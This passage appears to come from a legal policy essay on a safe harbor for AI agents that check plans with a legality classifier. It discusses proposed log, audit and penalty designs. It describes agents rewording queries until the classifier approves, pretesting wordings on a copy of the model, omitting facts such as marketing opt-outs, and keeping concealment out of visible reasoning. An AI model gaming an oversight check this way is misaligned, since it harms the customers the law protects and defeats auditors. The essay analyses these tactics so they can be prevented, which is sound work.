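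CEST's multiple-choice format also provides a safeguard that free text lacks. A CEST user who dislikes the result can change it only by choosing a different answer, and if the facts have not changed, at least one of the two answers is probably wrong. An auditor can check both against the contract. An agent writing to a language model could seek a different result by changing only the wording and keeping every fact the same.

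## Rewording the question until the answer is yes

Suppose the retailer's agent plans to email all 40,000 past customers, including the 1,200 who opted out of marketing. The email has one line about a recent order, followed by a discount code. Sending it to the 1,200 is lawful only if it counts as a service notice. The agent gives the classifier the full text and an accurate account of the recipients, and asks whether the retailer may send "this promotion, which opens with an order update". The verdict is "forbidden". The agent keeps rewording the question, and on its fourth attempt it asks about "this order update, which closes with a discount code". This time the verdict is "permitted".

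This is paraphrase shopping, which means submitting reworded queries about one act and relying on the most favorable verdict. The fourth query still describes the act faithfully. The three conditions for protection apply to each query separately, so checking them does not show that the same facts had already led to three refusals.

### Shopping, clarifying and changing the plan

Agents often have good reasons to ask twice. The first query may have left out that the 1,200 people opted out of text messages only. Adding that fact makes the query more complete, and the classifier should consider the plan afresh. The agent may also delete the discount code and ask about the shorter email. This changes the plan, and prompting principals to fix their plans is one of the main benefits of having a classifier. In both cases, the agent can point to a change between the queries other than the wording.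 If it instead drops an unfavorable fact, the rules on omissions apply.

Honest rewording is harder to distinguish from rewording meant only to get a yes. For example, a classifier might misread "blocked customers" as people who had blocked the shop, when the agent meant customers whose payments had failed. Correcting the phrase adds no new facts about the plan, but the agent has done nothing wrong by correcting it.

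A rule based on motive would require establishing why the agent asked again, and there may be no motive to find. Ordinary software retries an operation that fails, and an agent trained to finish tasks may do the same after a refusal. The customers who opted out receive the email whatever the reason. It is more practical to look at all the verdicts on the same facts and act, and ask whether the principal may rely on the most favorable one.

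### How much verdicts vary

An agent may be able to get a yes by asking the same question again, without rewording it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 US appeals court cases in which the judges had disagreed. They asked three models which side should win, 20 times per case, using identical text and the settings that should have made the answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which did not allow the same settings, gave both answers on 14 of 50 questions.

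The researchers chose hard questions, so the rates for routine marketing questions are probably much lower. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models had weighed the arguments differently.

If agents could always get a permissive answer by rewording the question, the people whom the law protects would lose every close case. One could argue that if both answers in such a case are reasonable, perhaps the retailer deserves protection whichever one it gets, and people do seek second opinions from lawyers. But a lawyer's opinion usually just helps to show that the client took care, while a permissive verdict from the classifier would end the retailer's liability.

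The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether cover for "car accessories" extends to a damaged navigation system. They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The models were GPT-4, GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2, Ministral and Gemma. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the nine versions produced both answers.

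That figure exaggerates the problem for a practical classifier. Several of the models were small or had no training in following instructions, and some of the questions would confuse a person, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Four of the nine question forms produced two-thirds of the minority answers. GPT-4 did better than most, but the published counts imply that about 18% of its answers differed from its own majority answer on the same dispute. Even without those four forms, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items.

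Some of the variation was also predictable. Researchers asked the largest Llama model whether it agreed that the policyholder was covered, and then whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. In the version trained to follow instructions, the share of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points between the two wordings. An agent that knew of such a pattern could use the favorable wording on its first try. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping" by interested parties.

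The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios and found that several models' answers varied considerably with the wording. His method is closer to what an agent shopping for a yes would do, since an agent can write thousands of versions of one query.

A very small change in wording can reverse a model's answer. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, examines a dispute over a prenuptial agreement in which a wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When a version of GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second". When the sentence instead mentioned "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

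Rewording seems to change newer models' answers less often, at least outside law. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models on 880 items that required judgments such as whether a statement is true or which of two passages better answers a question. They gave each model the same instruction twice, then a reworded one, to subtract the model's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the wording. On true-or-false questions, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer under both wordings 96.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 97.6%. The researchers tested no OpenAI models.

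Averages like these are a poor guide to borderline items, where the changes are likely to concentrate and where a principal has the most to gain by asking again. Consistency also depends on the setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 always repeated its own answer to true-or-false questions when the researchers queried it directly, but only 91% of the time when they ran it through agent software that sent items in batches of 50. An operator should therefore test a classifier inside the software that agents will use to reach it.

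An agent can also add legal arguments to the facts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models act as advocates, writing arguments for each side of 15 hard cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Another 20 models or model set-ups acted as judges. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if skill made no difference, but skill affected every judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, Gemini 3 Pro sided with the stronger one about 67% of the time and DeepSeek's chat model about 90%.

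The effect was about as large when the advocates had a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates had won mainly by finding better points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up, so presentation probably mattered as well as content. Each side in this experiment had an advocate, but nobody writes to the classifier on behalf of the people who opted out.

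Legal references carry a similar risk. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% correctly without documents, 92.5% with the right documents and only 13.4% with misleading ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 70.5% without documents to 14.0% with misleading ones. On other legal questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 87% to 52% when the researchers replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct.

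A classifier should therefore look up the law itself instead of relying on what the agent attaches. None of these legal tests covers a model from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear how often a current classifier would change its verdict on a reworded legal query.

### What repeated queries do to the error rate

Even a fairly reliable classifier is vulnerable if queries cost almost nothing. Suppose a plan is illegal and each wording has an independent chance *p* of winning approval by mistake. The chance of at least one approval in *n* tries is

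1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2, an agent that asks once succeeds 20% of the time, and one that asks ten times succeeds 89% of the time. A better classifier slows the agent down but may not stop it. If *p* is 0.05, the agent has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 92% chance within fifty. Even if *p* is 0.01, it has a 39% chance within fifty tries.

The classifier's operator could reword every query in nine ways and return the majority verdict. An illegal plan would then win approval only if at least five of the nine wordings went wrong. With *p* at 0.2, the chance is

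C(9,5) × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴ + C(9,6) × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ + … + 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.02

where C(9,5) is the number of ways to choose five wordings from nine. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 2%. But the agent can resubmit the plan and get a fresh vote. Ten votes give it about an 18% chance of at least one approval, which is almost what it had with a single query and no voting. Fifty votes give it 63%.

The operator could require approval under all nine wordings. Wrong approvals would almost disappear, but many lawful plans would fail. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful plan, 37% of lawful plans would be refused.

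### When the same plan fools every wording

These calculations assume that each wording has the same, independent chance of being approved. In practice, a classifier will approve some illegal plans however the agent describes them and reject others every time. The table compares three classifiers that each wrongly approve 20% of illegal plans on the first query.

| How the errors arise | One query | Best of ten queries | One vote of nine | Best of ten votes |
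|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every illegal plan has a 20% chance per wording | 20% | 89% | 2% | 18% |
| Half of illegal plans have a 40% chance per wording, the rest none | 20% | 50% | 13% | 48% |
| A fifth of illegal plans always pass, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlated errors make shopping less rewarding because many plans will fail whatever the wording. They also make voting much less useful, since the classifier tends to make the same mistake on all nine wordings. In the middle row, voting reduces first-try errors only from 20% to 13%, and ten votes help a shopper almost as much as ten single queries.

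Using nine different models instead of nine wordings may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a panel with independent errors.

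More accurate models can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses is better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8 votes, but lowered the panel's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5% because the added models made more mistakes of their own.

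Models seem to share leanings on legal tasks as well as on these non-legal ones. In the appeals court study, pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time, although each model agreed with the court only about half the time. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grading Thai bar exam essays. On points the regulations did not settle, none of 26 models reproduced the reading that a minority of human examiners adopted. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a plan is lawful.

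### How the IRS treats second attempts

People who apply for tax rulings have the same temptation, and the IRS deals with it mostly by requiring them to disclose earlier attempts. Under Rev. Proc. 2026-1, an applicant must state whether the IRS has already ruled on the same or a similar issue for the applicant, a related party or a predecessor. It must also disclose any earlier request that ended without a ruling, any request that is pending or being filed at the same time, and any preliminary meeting on the issue, with dates and other details for each. If the applicant or a related party files another such request while the first is pending, the applicant must tell the IRS.

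These duties cover requests "involving the same or similar issue", so an applicant cannot avoid them by rewording a request. They also cover requests that the applicant's lawyers or accountants submitted without getting a ruling. Under an equivalent rule for agents, an agent making its fourth query about the retailer's email would have to list the first three and their verdicts.

An applicant can also withdraw before it gets an unfavorable ruling. An IRS lawyer contacts the applicant within 21 days and, where possible, explains whether the likely recommendation is favorable. Later, if the IRS is going to rule against the applicant, it says so and gives the applicant ten days to withdraw. Without a further rule, companies could collect favorable rulings and leave no record of the unfavorable ones.

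An applicant can withdraw its request, but the IRS keeps the papers and generally notifies the officials who would audit the applicant's tax return. The notice may include the agency's views on the issue. The IRS generally does not send the notice if the applicant states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if the agency had not yet formed an adverse opinion.

The exception for abandoned plans would be valuable in a safe harbor for agents because a firm could check a doubtful plan and drop it without attracting attention. The authority would hear only about plans that went ahead after a refusal. But a false claim of abandonment would need a penalty, because an agent could submit one in a second.

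The IRS also helps applicants change their plans. If a fully favorable ruling looks unlikely, its lawyer will say whether minor changes would lead to one, but will not suggest precise changes that would materially alter the transaction. Its informal opinions do not bind the IRS. A classifier could similarly explain that the email would be lawful without the discount code. The agent could then change its plan, which is better than rewording the question, but a dishonest agent would also learn which detail to hide.

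Copying the IRS's refusal to rule on alternative plans or hypothetical situations makes less sense. That refusal saves the time of a few human experts and stops companies from using them as free tax planners. An agent choosing among three versions of a mailing should be able to check all three, since each check takes little compute and may lead it to a lawful version. Each query concerns a different act, and the safe harbor would protect the principal only for the version actually sent.

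A last restriction keeps taxpayers from taking the same question to a second office in search of a better answer. IRS directors, who issue simpler written answers called determination letters, will not issue one if the taxpayer has sent a similar question to the offices that issue letter rulings. A safe harbor that recognized several classifiers would need a similar restriction. The pairs of models in the appeals court study disagreed 21% to 30% of the time, so an agent could often get the answer it preferred by choosing the model.

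### Bond ratings and audit opinions

Companies can also shop among private experts. A bond issuer may ask several credit-rating agencies for a preliminary view and then hire only the most generous. This inflates the published rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. The highest of their three ratings will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. Investors who see only that rating cannot tell how many others the issuer turned down.

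A company that dislikes its auditor's view of a transaction can likewise look for an auditor with a different one. US securities rules require a listed company that changes auditors to disclose certain disagreements with the old auditor, and generally also to disclose if it consulted the new one beforehand about how to account for a particular transaction. As with tax rulings, the company can seek a second view but can't present it as the only one.

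Disclosure works in these markets only if a skeptical reader examines it. An investor, for example, can ask why a company changed auditors. But a list of three earlier refusals achieves little if a classifier treats the list as more text, so the law has to specify how those refusals affect the principal's protection.

### Which verdict should count

The simplest rule would make the first verdict binding. An illegal plan with a 20% chance of approval on the first query would then still have a 20% chance after fifty queries. But the rule would also make wrongful refusals permanent. If the classifier wrongly refuses 5% of lawful plans, the principals behind those plans could never earn protection, even though a second query would probably have succeeded.

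Allowing the agent one appeal after a refusal would solve most of this problem. The operator would put the question to the classifier in nine wordings and take the majority answer. If errors are independent, the appeal raises the chance of approving an illegal plan from 20% to only about 21.6%, because the majority vote approves 2% of the 80% refused at first. Almost every wrongly refused lawful plan would pass. If errors are correlated, the appeal would approve fewer lawful plans and more illegal ones.

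Another approach is to count every verdict on the same facts and protect the principal only if approvals outnumber refusals. Ten queries with two approvals would then amount to a refusal. The agent could still stop as soon as it was ahead, for example after a lucky first answer. But if each query has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that approvals will *ever* outnumber refusals is

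*p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

even if the agent can go on asking forever. An agent that could keep its best verdict and discard the rest would eventually succeed almost every time. A lawful plan with a 95% chance of approval would usually recover from an unlucky first refusal, since two more queries would be enough nine times out of ten.

Counting all the verdicts seems better than making the first answer binding, because it barely penalizes an agent for honest clarification and gives it little to gain from rewording the question until the answer is yes. Nobody has to determine why the agent reworded the question, either. Both rules require a complete record of earlier queries, and neither helps if the agent already knows which wording tends to get a yes, because it can use that wording every time.

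An agent might test different wordings in advance to find one that the classifier approves. If the classifier is a publicly available model, the agent can run its own copy, try a thousand versions and submit only the most successful one. Agents could also test wordings if the classifier accepted anonymous queries. The operator could make this testing less useful by randomly rewording recorded queries before the classifier reads them, since the rewording might remove a phrase that had worked in tests.

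An agent could also save its refused plans and resubmit them each time the operator updates the classifier, because an update can change the answer. In the prenuptial dispute, one OpenAI model favored "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1, while the later model that OpenAI recommended as a replacement favored "first" by more than 2 to 1. A principal should be able to benefit if the operator has corrected a real mistake, but a different answer from a new version does not show which version was wrong. Earlier refusals could keep counting unless the operator or a court identifies the error.

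### Taking the wording away from the agent

The operator can prevent much of this rewording by writing the question for the agent. The agent would enter facts such as the number of recipients, how many had opted out and the text of the email, and the operator's software would put them into a standard query. The tests by Purushothama and colleagues and by Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the question or instruction but kept the facts the same. A standard query would stop the agent from doing this without taking away anything an honest agent needs.

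The standard wording might still favor one answer, but the bias would be the same for every applicant, so the operator could measure it on cases with known answers and correct it. Grimmelman and colleagues found that swapping the spouses' names affected how readily GPT-4 models committed to an answer, so the software could replace names with neutral labels. It could also store the verdict for each set of entries and return that verdict whenever an agent submitted the same entries again.

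The agent could put its legal argument in a separate field. The classifier would first reach a verdict from the facts and the law it had retrieved, then report whether the agent's argument changed that verdict. If it did, the case would deserve a second look, perhaps by a model instructed to argue for the people who opted out. A changed verdict would not prove the argument wrong, since a good argument ought to make a difference.

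A form can't standardize everything, because some facts need a sentence or two of explanation, and the agent can reword those sentences. The operator could have another model rewrite them neutrally, but the agent could then look for wordings that this model fails to neutralize.

The email itself is harder still, because the agent wrote it and can change "20% off your next order" to "a thank-you for your recent order", keep the same discount code and submit the new text. This is technically a different act, but it would be shopping in substance, because the change gives no legal reason to treat the email differently. The test has to be whether the change could justify a different answer in law. If the test were whether the change altered the classifier's verdict, every successful shopper would pass. HMRC's exception for "contrived arrangements" addresses a similar problem, and similar disputes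 would be just as likely here.

### Shopping spread over many agents

A retailer with ten agents could have each agent submit one query about the same email. No agent would have asked twice, and each could truthfully say that it knew of no earlier query. In a large firm, this could happen by accident.

The IRS's disclosure duty covers related companies and the applicant's representatives. A safe harbor should likewise attribute an agent's queries to its principal, along with queries from the principal's subsidiaries and any marketing firm it hires. Unlike the IRS's rule, it could avoid relying on the applicant's knowledge, because the classifier's operator already receives the queries and its software can search for earlier ones when a new one arrives.

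The search for earlier queries should compare the planned acts, because an agent shopping for a yes will reword its query. Two queries with the same email text and recipient list probably concern the same mailing, even if they describe it differently. An agent could defeat a search for exact matches by changing one comma in the email or removing one recipient. A looser search would catch this but would sometimes group plans that differ legally, such as two mailings of the same email when only one goes to people who opted out. The agent should be able to see which earlier queries the operator counted and explain why one of them concerned a different plan.

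Attributing queries to the principal does not catch repeated rewording when the queries come from unrelated principals. Suppose a software company supplies agents to 500 retailers, and each agent asks once about a similar email in slightly different words. If the classifier mistakenly approves a fifth of the queries, the company learns 100 successful wordings and can give them to every agent it supplies, even though no retailer reworded a question and asked again. The rule on representatives would cover the company if it submitted the queries itself, but probably not if it only updated the agents' instructions.

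It would be unfair to count one retailer's refusals against another that didn't know about them, but the operator could still use the pattern of answers across retailers. If 500 nearly identical plans receive 100 approvals and 400 refusals, the classifier is unreliable on that question, and the operator can suspend protection for new queries until a person decides the answer. Retailers that had already relied on an approval in good faith would keep their protection, so some people who opted out would have no remedy for emails they had already received.

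## Recording queries and checking them against conduct

A rule that counts every verdict on a plan works only if someone records the verdicts. A query log does this, and it also lets a court compare an agent's description of its plan with what the agent did. A safe harbor for agents needs a more reliable record than CEST provides, because HMRC stores no individual CEST results and hirers have to save their own copies.

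### What each entry should contain

Suppose the retailer's agent relies on its fourth query, about an "order update, which closes with a discount code", and sends the email to all 40,000 past customers, including the 1,200 who opted out of marketing. Two years later, one of the 1,200 sues. An entry like this invented one would resolve most of the factual questions.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
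|---|---|---|
| Query | "May we send this order update, which closes with a discount code, to 40,000 past customers, 1,200 of whom have opted out of marketing?" | Did the agent disclose the opt-outs? |
| Attachments | Full text of the email; list of recipients | Did it send what it described? |
| Verdict | Permitted, without conditions; the classifier's reasons | What could the retailer rely on? |
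| Classifier | Version 7.2, its instructions and the law it retrieved | Can a court repeat the query? |
| Times | Query at 9:12:04 and verdict at 9:12:09 on March 3 | Did the agent ask before it acted? |
| Agent | Mailing agent 14, working for campaign agent 3 | Which records could the agent open? |
| Principal | The retailer's company registration number | Who can claim the protection? |
| Earlier queries | Three that morning, all forbidden | Did the agent shop for its answer? |
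| Act | Mail service's job 5518: 40,000 messages from 9:20 | Did the act match the query? |

The log needs the agent's exact words because a summary could hide how the agent reworded its query. Besides recording the classifier's version number, the operator must keep old versions in working order, because a court that wants to test whether a missing fact mattered has to run the same version again with that fact added.

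The agent can't fill in the last row when it submits the query. The mail service has to add it after the mailing, using a reference number that the agent attached to both the query and the mailing. The retailer should also save a copy of its opt-out list as it stood at 9:20, since the list will keep changing.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar comparison with invented records. A firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, an authorization server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent logged the email, and the mail gateway recorded delivery one second after that. All three records show the same recipient and attachment, so the email complied. For another email, the agent's log entry has no reference number, and the firm has lost the authorization server's records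 for that hour. Zhao leaves that case undecided because a missing record of approval does not prove that nobody approved the email.

### How to show that nobody altered the log

If the retailer later altered the entry to read "38,800 past customers" and omit the opt-outs, several standard techniques, used together, would expose the change.

The first is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A log can chain its entries together by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, the hash of entry *n* is

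*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

If the retailer edits entry 812, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 813. But a retailer that controls the whole log can recompute every later hash and produce an unbroken chain. An outsider can detect this only if they have a hash from the original chain.

A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. The classifier's operator signs the query and verdict with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator signed exactly that text. The retailer can't forge the signature without the private key. However, the operator could sign a false entry years later and backdate it.

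A trusted timestamp prevents this backdating. The operator sends the entry's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. This signature proves that the entry existed by that time, so the operator couldn't have written it after a later complaint. The hash doesn't reveal the query to the service.

An append-only public log lets outsiders check the whole sequence of entries. Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, is such a log. Its software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is among a million others, the log's operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which an auditor can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

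The operator of a public log could still show one version to the retailer and another to an auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' work, addresses this by having independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. A log that the retailer runs alone has no such check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that making such a log append-only does not remove the need to trust its operator.

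Publishing only hashes keeps the queries mostly private, but an outsider can guess a short query, hash the guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

### Why an unaltered log can still be false

These techniques show that an entry has not changed since the operator recorded it. They cannot show that the entry was true or reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent falsely wrote that nobody had opted out, the log will preserve that statement unchanged.

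The software that runs an AI agent usually also writes the record of the agent's work. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one such program for coding agents omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The program kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one command per reply. If the model sends several, the program rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, commands were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

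A second record, kept outside that software, was much more useful. The researchers logged what passed between the program and the model and compared this log with the program's own account. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 clean ones. Without the log, a majority of three human readers recognized only 37% of the altered records.

The second record has to cover the fact in dispute. A mail service can confirm that the agent sent 40,000 messages, but showing which recipients had opted out requires the retailer's opt-out list. If the retailer's phone system has been discarding opt-outs, that list is incomplete, and the best evidence may be customer complaints.

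### Who should keep the log

If the retailer keeps the log, its plans stay in-house, but it can record the approval and omit the three refusals. The classifier's operator receives every query, so the retailer can't hide any from it, but the operator doesn't observe the mailing. The operator may also want to delete the record of a mistaken approval, especially if it has to pay for the classifier's errors. It could protect the retailer against this by sending a signed receipt with each verdict.

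A third-party log keeper has less reason to favor either side, but it adds cost and sees only what others submit. It may also do its job badly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One analysis found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not. A log keeper that retailers choose and pay might likewise be tempted to ignore gaps.

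The best arrangement is probably for the operator to keep the queries and verdicts, the mail service to keep a record of what it sent, and a third party to hold only the hashes. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose something similar in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft internet standard that expired in November 2026. The user's software, the agent and any outside service would each record their own part of the interaction, and a shared identifier would link the records. The outside service would record the request it received rather than the agent's account of it.

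### Identifying the agent and its principal

A log entry that names "mailing agent 14" is useful only if a court can tell which company the agent worked for. *AI-Auth*, a 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires every agent to have a unique identifier, which has to remain stable if it is used in audit records. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could also link an agent to the subagents it creates, so that the agent can't hide a harmful task by dividing it among them.

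An identifier alone does not establish legal responsibility. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible. Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions, as license plates do for cars. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim.

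Hadfield argues for public registration of agents, partly modeled on company registration, so that people know whom to sue. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and a government could remove most of the agent's economic value by revoking its registration.

The company's identity matters more for a safe harbor than the agent's, because earlier refusals count against the company the agent acts for. Filing those refusals under the company's registration number would stop the company from escaping them by starting a new agent.

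### What current rules require

Existing logging duties would not produce a record like the one above. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. An agent that sends marketing emails would probably not count as high-risk.

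Article 12 will not apply until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Companies that provide such systems must then keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. That minimum is too short for a safe harbor, since HMRC withdrew the Medical Protection Society's ruling almost ten years after giving it. The operator should keep each entry for as long as anyone can bring a claim about the act.

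### Tying a statement to a transaction

Payment companies have gone further than lawmakers in linking what an agent may do with what it does. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a customer who won't be present for a purchase first signs a set of limits, called an open mandate, which includes the agent's public key. The process then runs as follows:

1. The merchant signs a description of the goods and the price.
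2. The agent signs a closed mandate containing the hash of that description.
3. The merchant's software checks that the hash matches and the purchase is within the customer's limits.
4. The merchant returns a receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the mandate.

In a dispute, anyone with these documents can recompute the hashes and check that they belong to the same purchase. The protocol requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checking, because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

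Mastercard and Google introduced a related system in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Each party sees only the details it needs.

A safe harbor could use the same method, although neither system checks whether a purchase is legal. The operator would sign a verdict containing the hashes of the email and the recipient list. The mail service would recompute both hashes and refuse the job if either differed. If the agent got approval for 38,800 recipients and then tried to mail 40,000, the service would block the mailing instead of leaving a court to discover the difference later. The service could also refuse a verdict that the agent had already used, so that each approval covered only one mailing.

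Requiring an exact match works better for an email than for acts that change along the way. A freight agent may have to choose another truck at the last minute, so the software would need to check limits, such as the weight and destination, instead of one fixed plan. Even an exact match shows only that the agent did what it described, so the mail service would still send the email if the agent had hidden the opt-outs from the classifier.

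### Audits and penalties

Finding hidden facts requires audits, in which someone compares queries with the principal's records. If audits are the only way to catch the retailer, withholding a fact does not pay when

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain

Suppose hiding the 1,200 opt-outs would earn the retailer $10,000. If auditors check 5% of queries and notice 80% of the omissions in those they check, the retailer has a 4% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.04 = $250,000 to make hiding the opt-outs unprofitable on average.

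The penalty here means everything the retailer loses if auditors catch it, including ordinary fines. The $120,000 fine for the 1,200 emails is not enough by itself to deter the false query. The law could add a fine of more than $130,000 for the false query, or auditors could check more than 10.4% of queries, since at that rate the $120,000 fine would be enough.

Checking more queries costs little when the relevant facts are in digital records. Software could compare every recipient list with the retailer's opt-out list. If it did so for every query and still noticed 80% of omissions, a penalty above $12,500 would be enough. More expensive audits could then concentrate on facts that software can't easily check, such as what a manager promised a customer by phone.

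Auditors can pick queries at random or concentrate on suspicious ones, such as those that followed several refusals. Suppose they can check 500 of 10,000 queries, and 200 of the 10,000 omit a material fact. Software flags 1,000 queries as suspicious, including 120 of those 200. The table assumes that auditors notice 80% of the omissions in the queries they check and that each omission is worth $10,000.

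| Queries checked | Omissions found, on average | Penalty needed for flagged queries | Penalty needed for other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 8 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 500 flagged | 48 | $25,000 | No penalty is enough |
| 400 flagged and 100 others at random | 39 | $31,250 | $1,125,000 |

Checking only flagged queries finds the most omissions, but an agent that learns to avoid the flags faces no risk. The mixed plan leaves every agent some risk, but few firms could pay its $1.1 million penalty, and few courts would impose that much over a $10,000 gain. Random checks also let auditors estimate how common omissions are, which they can't do from flagged queries because those aren't typical.

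A log makes repeated cheating riskier. A retailer that omits a fact from its queries about fifty separate mailings, each with an independent 4% chance of discovery, has an 87% chance of being caught at least once. Auditors can then go back through its other queries. The public also helps auditors, because people who opted out will notice the emails, whereas nobody receives anything suspicious when a shop splits a cash deposit.

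The detection rate is the hardest number to establish, because auditors don't know what they missed. They could measure it by planting test queries with known omissions. Zhao proposes a similar test for agent logs, with known violations and deliberately deleted records. If auditors notice only 8% of omissions instead of 80%, the penalty in the original example rises from $250,000 to $2.5 million.

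### Whether to record the agent's reasoning

Auditors who find an omission may want to know whether it was deliberate. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log could include this reasoning. If the agent wrote "leave out the opt-outs, or the answer will be no", an auditor would have strong evidence that it hid them on purpose.

The absence of such a sentence proves much less, because a model might be able to keep a plan out of its visible reasoning or carry it out without writing any reasoning. An agent's written reasoning could therefore look innocent even if the agent left out the opt-outs to get approval.

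The sequence of queries and files is harder to disguise than what the agent writes, provided someone other than the agent records it. Suppose the agent opened the opt-out list at 9:05, mentioned the list in a query at 9:07, received a refusal, and resubmitted the query at 9:08 without mentioning the list. That would be good evidence of concealment, whatever the agent wrote in between. Under a strict rule, intent would affect only the additional penalty anyway.

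### The cost of asking candidly

The main objection to a detailed log is that it could discourage firms from using the classifier. The log might contain customer lists, planned mergers and unannounced products, all valuable to thieves and competitors. A candid query can also incriminate the firm that submits it, while a competitor that never asks can claim it didn't know the risk. For example, if a retailer's agent asks whether it may email people who opted out, gets a refusal and sends the email anyway, the log helps to prove that the retailer knew the risk.

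Recent US decisions give firms little assurance that their queries would stay private. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defense notes he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude, as Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*. A Texas court reached the opposite result for a party that had consulted ChatGPT about a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the team's prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

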